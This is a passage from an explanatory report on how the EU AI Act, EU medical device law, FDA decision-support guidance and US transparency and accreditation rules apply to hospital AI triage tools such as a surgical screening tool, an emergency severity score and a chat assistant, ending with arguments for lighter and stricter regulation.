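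Penda could test this directly by having a second clinician examine a random sample of patients from both groups on the same day, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The second clinician would judge the patient's care instead of the quality of the note. If treatment errors fall from 57% to 49%, about 2,300 patients would be enough to detect the difference, even allowing for patients who share a clinician. That is a small fraction of the number needed to detect a change in treatment failures.

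## What the law requires of hospital triage tools

Federal law probably did not require Stanford to test SCM Navigator on past charts before hospitalists used it, or to collect their feedback afterwards. The hospital did both under its own approval process. The European Union will require testing and monitoring of emergency triage tools from December 2027 and of many AI medical devices from August 2028.

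### Emergency triage in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale.

Annex III includes emergency triage, but in an awkwardly worded entry. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, the entry covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Read literally, the last phrase refers to software that dispatches triage systems, which makes little sense. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the literal reading, but their examples of high-risk systems include software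 that prioritizes patients in an emergency department. The entry does not cover software that schedules medical appointments.

A hospital can't avoid the high-risk label by having a nurse approve every decision, because in the European Commission's view human review does not change what a system is for. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as sorting documents or preparing material for a later assessment. But the draft rules out this exemption for software that recommends a decision in a particular case or profiles people. Profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health, so an emergency severity score seems to count as profiling.

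The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Duties of providers and hospitals

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and releases it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that builds its own tool is both, because the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) count first use by the developer itself as a release. These are the main duties for a high-risk system:

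| | Provider | Hospital as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | Follow the instructions; check that the input data it controls are suitable |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Let users understand, overrule and stop the system | Assign competent, trained people |
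| Monitoring | Collect and analyze performance data after release | Watch the system in use and report risks |
| Serious incidents | Tell the authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Tell the provider immediately |

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, deployers must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public hospitals must assess how an Annex III system would affect patients' fundamental rights before they first use it.

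The Act does not set a minimum sensitivity or number of test cases. Technical standards should supply some of this detail, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

The Act also does not require anyone to check a random sample of unflagged patients. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept monitoring data with heavy verification bias.

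The provider of an Annex III triage tool that is not a medical device assesses its own compliance and does not need an outside body to approve the tool.

A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to health that the system caused "directly or indirectly". The hospital must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under draft guidance (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the provider doesn't respond in that time, the hospital takes over the provider's reporting duties (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). If the tool is a medical device, harm to health must be reported through the system for devices instead, and reporting under the AI Act covers only violations of fundamental rights.

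These deadlines help only if someone connects the harm to the tool, which is much less likely with a next-day surgical screen than with emergency triage.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of the amendments.

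A tool already in use on the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing a language model that the vendor has withdrawn would count as a significant change.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use these systems, though the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Omnibus also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards when they need it to detect and correct bias.

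### When triage software is a medical device

Under EU law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. Most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an independent organization that certifies devices) must assess it. An AI device that requires this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act.

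According to Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR*, devices that hospitals make and use themselves are exempt from most device requirements if no equivalent device with a CE mark, the sign of EU conformity, meets the patients' needs. The hospital must still satisfy the basic safety and performance requirements, document how it made the device and review experience with its use. It can't pass the device on to another institution.

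*Blocking the Reflection* (Verhees, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of January 2026 only one language-model system for decisions about individual patients, Prof. Valmed, was classed as a medical device in the EU. With so few certified alternatives, hospitals can more easily claim the in-house exception for now, but a hospital could lose it if a company certifies an equivalent product.

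The law firm Osborne Clarke and the European Commission seem to disagree about whether the AI Act's Annex III and product rules can both apply to an emergency triage tool that is also a medical device. The firm's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes that they apply at the same time. But the Commission's draft applies the Annex III rule to triage tools "if Article 6(1) AI Act is not applicable", and Article 6(1) is the product rule. This seems to mean that only one of the two applies.

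The answer determines whether the maker of a certified triage device must comply in December 2027 or August 2028. It also matters for hospitals that build their own. Under the in-house exception, their devices need no certificate from a notified body, so they arguably fall outside the product rule. An emergency triage tool would then still come under Annex III of the AI Act, and the hospital would have to comply by December 2027.

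### Decision support outside FDA regulation

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) authority over medical devices. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
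3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them.

The conditions are law, but FDA's interpretation of them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance. The January 2026 version is more lenient than the 2022 one about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate. FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", and this leniency doesn't cover software that predicts time-critical events.

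Time matters because the exemption is based on the assumption that a clinician can check the advice. A hospitalist with an afternoon to review tomorrow's surgical list can open the chart and read the note, but a triage nurse with two minutes may have to accept or reject a severity level without doing so. The pathology experiment supports the FDA's concern, because it found that participants anchored more strongly on AI suggestions under time pressure.

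Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the agency moved its discussion of time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth, with little effect on its overall approach. The new guidance still doesn't define "time-critical". The National Law Review notes that at least one passage keeps the old interpretation, possibly by mistake.

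Software that fails any of the conditions may need FDA clearance before sale, and its manufacturer must report serious malfunctions and injuries. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. No general federal rule requires local accuracy tests or monitoring for software outside device regulation, but a 2024 civil-rights rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in their decision support tools.

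### Transparency rules and accreditation guidance

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required companies that sell certified EHR software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data, how it was validated and how often it will be rechecked. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include language models that classify patients or recommend care.

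The rule requires disclosure but sets no accuracy threshold. It applies to the software company, not the hospital. For a tool that a hospital builds itself, the EHR must provide a place to record these facts, but the hospital doesn't have to fill it in.

In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing this disclosure requirement as part of a larger cut in certification rules. The proposal did not change the law. Hospitals that depend on the disclosures could write the same requirement into their contracts.

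The most direct US guidance on local testing is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organizations. They recommend that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, check that it suits local patients, and monitor it more closely the more it influences care. They also recommend reporting safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

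This guidance is not an accreditation standard, so a hospital doesn't fail an inspection just for ignoring it. Hospitals also choose their own measures, and Stanford's monitoring plans are more specific than anything the guidance recommends.

### Three tools under both systems

The table gives the most likely classifications. No regulator has ruled on these examples as described.

| Tool | EU AI Act | FDA | Main dispute |
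|---|---|---|---|
| Next-day surgical triage | High-risk if it is a device that needs outside assessment | Probably not a device | Whether choosing patients for a specialist team is a medical purpose |
| Emergency severity score | High-risk | Probably a device | Which EU date applies; what counts as time-critical |
| Chat assistant | Depends on its intended uses | Depends on its intended uses | Whether written limits on use are enough |

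There is a good case that a tool like SCM Navigator falls outside FDA regulation. It reads text, advises a physician a day ahead, and quotes the evidence for its answer. The CITI Program also lists software that matches patient records to clinical guidelines as an example that typically meets the third condition. However, many of Stanford's criteria rest on its own faculty's experience, so they are guidelines only in a loose sense. The case would be much weaker if the hospital let the tool decide without a physician, which Wang and colleagues suggest might eventually be possible.

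In the EU, the surgical tool probably doesn't count as emergency triage because it covers planned operations. A hospital could argue that the tool only organizes the hospitalists' work, like scheduling software. But it assesses each patient's medical risk to help decide who gets extra care, and that looks more like a medical purpose. A public hospital would also have to consider another Annex III entry, on eligibility for essential public services, "including healthcare services". That entry seems to be meant for access to public benefits, not the choice of doctor for someone already in hospital, but its wording is broad.

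The emergency severity score is the clearest case in Europe. In the United States, its maker could argue that there is time to review the advice, but the argument would be weak. A patient with a sprained ankle can wait two hours, but the tool has to rate everyone, and the nurse doesn't know in advance which patients can wait. Showing the reasons beside the score would help the nurse but would not remove the time limit.

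A chat assistant can serve as three different tools, depending on the request. Asking for last month's potassium results is retrieval, asking which antibiotic to prescribe is decision support, and asking it to rank everyone in the waiting room is emergency triage. Both legal systems focus on what the developer intended the tool to do, so the instructions and training material matter a great deal.

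Osborne Clarke warns that the Commission's draft treats foreseeable uses as intended unless the provider clearly excludes them. A hospital should therefore state that its assistant is not for emergency triage, and check its logs for such use. If that use is regular, the disclaimer will be hard to defend. In the United States, an exemption is more plausible if the assistant links to its sources, as Duke's Scout does.

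### Arguments for lighter and stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that regulation keeps useful tools away from patients. *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports that the FDA described its January changes as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In Europe, the trade association MedTech Europe complained of duplicated requirements and asked for a delay until August 2029, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that many care providers postpone even software that writes visit notes, which might count as low-risk, to avoid legal uncertainty.

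Delaying a triage tool has a downside when existing care is poor. A rule that kept a tool like SCM Navigator out of use for two years would leave a hospital relying on manual screening, which missed many eligible patients at Stanford.

EU legislators partly accepted the complaint that the AI Act duplicates device law. They kept AI medical devices under the Act's high-risk rules, but the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties can be limited because device law already gives equivalent protection.

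One argument for stricter rules is that hospitals can adopt tools that perform poorly when no one requires them to test. Hundreds adopted Epic's first sepsis model, which did badly in Michigan's external test. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA has withdrawn its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, the day after it released its new decision support guidance.

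The American exemption also depends on whether clinicians can review the advice, not whether they do. Stanford's hospitalists left few verdicts on patients labelled "Negative", and the health workers in Kano hardly distinguished good advice from bad. This evidence of weak review is the strongest argument for stricter rules, because human review is the main reason for regulating these tools lightly.

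Instead of requiring a certificate for every tool, the law could impose a narrower duty to test each tool on local cases that clinicians had labelled without seeing the tool's answers, and then to check a random sample of the patients it didn't flag in live use.
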